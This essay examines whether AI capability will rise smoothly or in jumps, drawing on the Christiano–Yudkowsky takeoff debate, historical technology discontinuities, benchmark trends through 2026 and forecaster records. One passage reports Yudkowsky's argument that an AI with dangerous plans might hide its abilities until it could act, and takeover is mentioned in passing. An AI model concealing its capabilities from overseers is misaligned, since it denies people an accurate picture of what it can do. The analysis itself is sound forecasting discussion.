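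If you assigned a probability to each of Deep Blue's legal moves, and another program, RandomBlue, picked its moves at random with those probabilities, you would have the same expectations about both programs' next move. But you would expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose. A surprising move by Deep Blue is probably good for a reason you missed, while one by RandomBlue is probably a blunder. Yudkowsky raises the same puzzle in *Belief in Intelligence*. He would guess the same move for Kasparov as for a lesser grandmaster, so his belief that Kasparov is the better player has to be about something other than the moves.

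Arbital's *Vinge's Principle* extends this to AI systems that build their own successors. Such a system has to approve the new design without knowing exactly what the successor will do.

The argument is sound but has limits. In a game as simple as noughts and crosses, people already know the best moves. Also, the stronger player nearly always wins at chess, whereas a research problem may be too hard for anyone, so an AI's superior skill is weaker evidence that it will solve the problem.

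More importantly, the argument is about particular actions and implies nothing about how quickly ability grows. Nobody could foresee Deep Blue's moves, yet chess ratings followed a trend. Vinge himself expected superhuman intelligence between 2005 and 2030, largely because computer hardware had improved so steadily. If his argument is right, it would be hard to predict what a superhuman AI would discover, and therefore what the world would be like afterwards, even if the AI's ability had risen smoothly.

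### A slightly worse AI first

Paul Christiano took up Hanson's side of the old debate in a 2018 essay, "Takeoff Speeds". He argued that before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will probably build a slightly worse one, which would already transform the world. One of his reasons was that if a company can raise enough money to train an AI that could take over the world, then six months earlier it would have been worth raising half as much to train one that merely transformed the world, and earning enormous profits in the meantime.

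Christiano expected world economic output to double within some four-year period before it first doubled within a single year. Output currently doubles about every 25 years, according to Scott Alexander's summary of the dispute, *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*. That is growth of a little under 3% a year, while doubling in four years takes about 19% a year and doubling in one takes 100%. Christiano thus expected several years of extraordinary growth before the most extreme growth began.

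He applied the same reasoning to recursive self-improvement. He agreed that AI would help develop better AI and that this would lead to runaway growth, but he expected AI to be mediocre at this work before it was great at it. He wasn't certain of any of this, and Alexander reports that he put the chance of a fast takeoff at about one in three.

### Chimpanzees and missing pieces

Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) debated the essay online, with Yudkowsky responding to it passage by passage. He accepted that inventions have precursors, but denied that a precursor with 95% of the technology has close to 95% of the effect. He argued that chimpanzees have brains much like ours but have made no progress toward reaching the Moon, and that nobody launched a cryptocurrency a year before Bitcoin with nearly all the same ideas and a tenth of the transactions. He also said that AlphaGo added little to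 earlier AI techniques but still broke the trend in computer Go performance.

Christiano had tried to answer the point about chimpanzees in advance, arguing that evolution did not select them for science or technology and so could easily have missed a simple change that would have made them much better at both. Alexander compares this to a company that makes brilliant products but has forgotten to set up a sales department, so its sales jump overnight when it finally does. AI developers want their systems to be useful, so Christiano expected them to make such changes early.

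Yudkowsky replied that it didn't matter what evolution had selected for. A fairly small number of genetic changes had turned a chimpanzee-like brain into one that can design nuclear plants, so he argued that there must be designs in which a small addition makes a mind far more general. He imagined a developer who gives an AI perception, memory and a library of concepts, then adds the ability to reflect on its own thinking and runs it on a hundred times as many processors.

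He also thought economic output was the wrong thing to watch. Regulators might keep self-driving cars off the roads for years, and an AI with dangerous plans might hide its abilities until it could carry them out, so economic growth could stay normal until a catastrophe. *A slow takeoff might still look fast* gives a simpler reason why output may be a late signal. Suppose AI makes up 1% of the economy and doubles every year while everything else grows by 3%. AI adds one percentage point to economic growth in the first year and about 35 in the seventh, even though its own growth rate never changes.

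Yudkowsky returned to the nuclear pile when discussing self-improvement, objecting that multiplication factors of 0.999 and 1.001 give completely different results. That is true, but in his simple model from 2008, a factor of 0.99 already multiplies an initial gain by 100, and 0.999 by 1,000. If the factor rose gradually, people would see larger and larger effects before it reached 1. They would get no such warning if one new model raised it from 0.5 to 1.1. So the two men disagree mainly about how large the steps between AI systems will be.

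Alexander thought a hidden gap of this size needed more evidence than Yudkowsky had offered, because AI was already helping researchers a little. Since then, AI's contribution has grown gradually, as Christiano expected. This is some evidence for Christiano's view, though Yudkowsky also expected steady progress until shortly before the end.

### Jumps in older technologies

Both men could keep finding examples that supported their views. AI Impacts tried to be more systematic and studied 38 trends in about 21 areas, from bridge spans to explosives. For each new data point, the researchers extended the earlier trend and calculated how many years ahead of it the new point was. For example, if a measure had been rising by 2 a year, stood at 600 five years ago and is now 800, it has made 100 years of progress in five years, so it is 95 years ahead. They recorded every jump of more than ten years,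 called those of at least 100 years "large", and judged a jump "robust" if it clearly departed from the earlier trend.

Of the 38 trends, 20 had at least one jump of more than ten years. The researchers traced these jumps to 63 events, but only ten caused jumps that were both large and robust. On average, such jumps accounted for 14% of the progress in a trend. The share is probably lower for technology in general, because the researchers chose trends where they expected jumps. *A prior for technological discontinuities* reports a separate sample in which 12 of 50 technologies had a big discontinuity. If a third of those met the stricter standard, as its author assumes, 8% of the technologies would qualify, compared with 32% of AI Impacts' trends.

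Some of the ten events fit Yudkowsky's picture well. Explosives became four times as powerful for their weight over about a thousand years, and then the first nuclear weapons were more than 2,000 times as powerful for their weight as the best earlier explosives. Superconductors, materials that carry electricity without resistance, are an even better example, because researchers were already looking for ones that worked at higher temperatures. Theory seemed to rule out anything above about 30 kelvin, but in 1987 researchers found a ceramic that worked above 90 kelvin, a jump equal to 140 years of progress at the previous rate. So people can overlook a whole class of better designs even when they are trying to improve the right thing, which weakens Christiano's answer about chimpanzees.

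In other cases, ordinary progress caused the jump. The Wright brothers' plane of 1903 flew at about 30 miles an hour, roughly as fast as the best ocean liners. Planes got faster every year, but this didn't affect the record for crossing the Atlantic until a plane could fly about 1,600 miles without stopping. When that happened in 1919, the record speed roughly quadrupled.

The size of a jump can also depend on the trend fitted to earlier data. The *Great Eastern*, a steamship about five times as heavy as any before it, was around 400 years ahead of the trend if ship sizes had been growing exponentially, but only 11 to 13 years ahead if their growth rate had been rising.

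AI Impacts found no jump of more than ten years' worth of progress in either of the two AI trends it studied, chess ratings and image recognition errors. This is only partly reassuring, because AI now changes so much in a year that a jump of one year's progress, far too small for the study to count, could matter a great deal.

### The record from 2023 to 2026

The Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks, has risen fairly smoothly. Its best score rose from 125.8 for GPT-4 in March 2023 to 142.3 for OpenAI's o1 in December 2024, 150 for GPT-5 in August 2025 and 167 for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* puts the rise at about 15 points a year since April 2024, nearly twice the earlier pace. A later Epoch AI analysis gives 14 points a year since September 2024, and the rise from GPT-5 to Astra was about 16 points a year. Progress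 on the index therefore sped up once and then stayed close to its new pace. Some of this smoothness comes from combining benchmarks, since jumps on individual ones partly cancel out if they happen at different times.

METR measures AI progress by a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. The horizon was 3.5 minutes for GPT-4, 214 minutes for GPT-5 and about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026. In *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), METR estimated that the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024, though later estimates by others are closer to four months. For an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, METR could report only that the horizon was at least 16 hours, because it considers its tasks unreliable for measuring anything longer. The result therefore doesn't show whether progress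 has since sped up or slowed down.

The scores on ARC-AGI-3 look very different. This benchmark comes from the ARC Prize Foundation, which Chollet co-founded, and puts an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without explaining the rules. People can solve all of the environments. The table gives the best scores under comparable conditions and the odds they imply if treated as probabilities of success.

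| Date in 2026 | Model | Score | Odds of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.5% | 1 to 199 |
| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.2% | 1 to 2.3 |
| 3 September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 1.7 to 1 |

The score rose from almost nothing to nearly two-thirds in less than six months. On the same day in September, Astra also scored 99.9% with software that used OpenAI's own method of managing the model's memory of the game. The extra 37 points came from that software, not from a better model.

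The same rise looks smooth when measured in odds. The odds roughly tripled each month, both from March to July and from July to September. But it is easy to find a scale that makes only three results look regular, and nobody used this one to predict them. Yudkowsky had warned that there would always be some smooth trend to point to afterwards.

### How steady progress becomes a jump

A score can jump suddenly because a task needs many correct steps. Suppose a task has 50 steps, one mistake ruins it, and each step succeeds independently with probability *p*. The chance of completing the task is *p*^50. The next table shows how this chance changes if each new model makes half as many mistakes as the last.

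| Chance of a mistake per step | Success on 50-step tasks | Length of task with 50% success |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.001% | 3 steps |
| 10% | 0.5% | 7 steps |
| 5% | 8% | 14 steps |
| 2.5% | 28% | 27 steps |
| 1.25% | 53% | 55 steps |
| 0.625% | 73% | 111 steps |

The underlying improvement is the same in every row. The middle column alone would suggest no useful progress at first, then a leap from 0.5% to 53% in three models. The last column roughly doubles each time, much like METR's time horizon. The same models can therefore show a steady trend on one measure and a jump on another.

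In real tasks, an agent can notice a mistake and correct it. Suppose a model that gets 10% of steps wrong learns to catch and fix nine out of ten of its mistakes. Its effective error rate falls to 1%, and its success rate on 50-step tasks rises at once from 0.5% to 61%. Gaining one missing ability causes this jump, as Yudkowsky would expect, but the score is almost the same as it would be after several rounds of gradual improvement. The ARC-AGI-3 results alone aren't enough to determine which of these happened.

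A measure that improves smoothly may also fail to predict when useful abilities will appear. Matthew Barnett pointed out in a comment on Alexander's summary that the GPT models had continued an existing trend in perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts the next word. Another commenter, Gwern, correctly replied that nobody could have told from the perplexity figures which tasks the models would learn to do. Christiano challenged Yudkowsky to name a measure he cared about, such as revenue or jobs, and offered to predict gradual change in that too.

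Genewein and colleagues attribute the gains in algorithmic efficiency largely to many small changes, with fewer coming from breakthroughs like the transformer. This is some evidence for Christiano's expectations about the research itself, but small changes can still add up to an ability that crosses a threshold.

The most plausible way for research to change suddenly may be for AI to cross a threshold, as planes did when they could first fly across the Atlantic. AI systems already write code and read papers much faster than people, but they often need help before they finish a long project. Their time horizon, the length of project they can complete without help, is similar to a plane's range. If it grows to cover a whole research project, years of accumulated gains in speed could take effect at once. People who track both speed and time horizon should have some warning, because they can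 see the threshold getting closer.

### How forecasters have done

Early forecasts of AI had a poor record. *How We're Predicting AI* found that people tended to predict AI would arrive in 15 to 25 years, no matter when they made the prediction, and that no category of predictors did noticeably better than the others.

More recent forecasts have often been too cautious. Yudkowsky and Christiano eventually found one question to bet on, whether AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad within a few years, which Yudkowsky thought somewhat more likely. In July 2025, Google DeepMind and OpenAI both announced gold-medal scores. Alexander had suggested beforehand that such a result should move people a little towards Yudkowsky's view. The shift should be small because progress could be faster than Christiano expected and still be continuous.

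In April and May 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts and "superforecasters", people with unusually good forecasting records, when AGI would arrive. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gives medians of 2050 for the experts and 2047 for the superforecasters, assuming AGI arrives before 2100. In another 2026 report, the institute concluded from recent benchmark results that the median expert was substantially underestimating progress. As of July, users of the forecasting site Metaculus expected the first general AI system in October 2032. These dates aren't directly comparable, because the institute's demanding definition requires an AI to outperform nine out of ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation.

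Errors in the estimated growth rate of time horizons compound, as they do for computing power. In METR's longer record, from 2019 to 2025, time horizons appeared to double about every seven months. If they double every four months instead, a forecast at the old rate will be too low by a factor of about six after two years, even if there is no sudden jump in capability.

### Passing civilization in small steps

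A startling benchmark result is weak evidence that AI has passed civilization. Even a perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 would only match what individuals can already do without a laboratory or a research field. The institute's definition of AGI also compares AI with individual professionals.

Steady progress could take AI much further than that. In the expert-group test, an AI has to surpass about 200,000 years of expert work. At 2,000 working hours a year, that is 400 million hours, or 25 million times METR's 16-hour limit. Getting there from 16 hours would take about 25 doublings, which is a little over eight years at one doubling every four months, or more than fourteen years at one every seven months.

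This is an illustration, not a forecast. Nobody knows whether the trend will last that long, and a very long task for one person is different from a problem that takes thousands of people. METR's tasks also come mostly from software, so a longer horizon on those tasks wouldn't shorten a drug trial. But the calculation involves only more doublings like those METR has already measured, with no sudden jump.

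Genewein and colleagues think the arrival of AGI may be more like the start of a series of large changes than one great step, as AI brings breakthroughs in one field after another. In that case, AI might pass experts in mathematics many years before it passes those in medicine, and there might be no particular date on which it overtook civilization.
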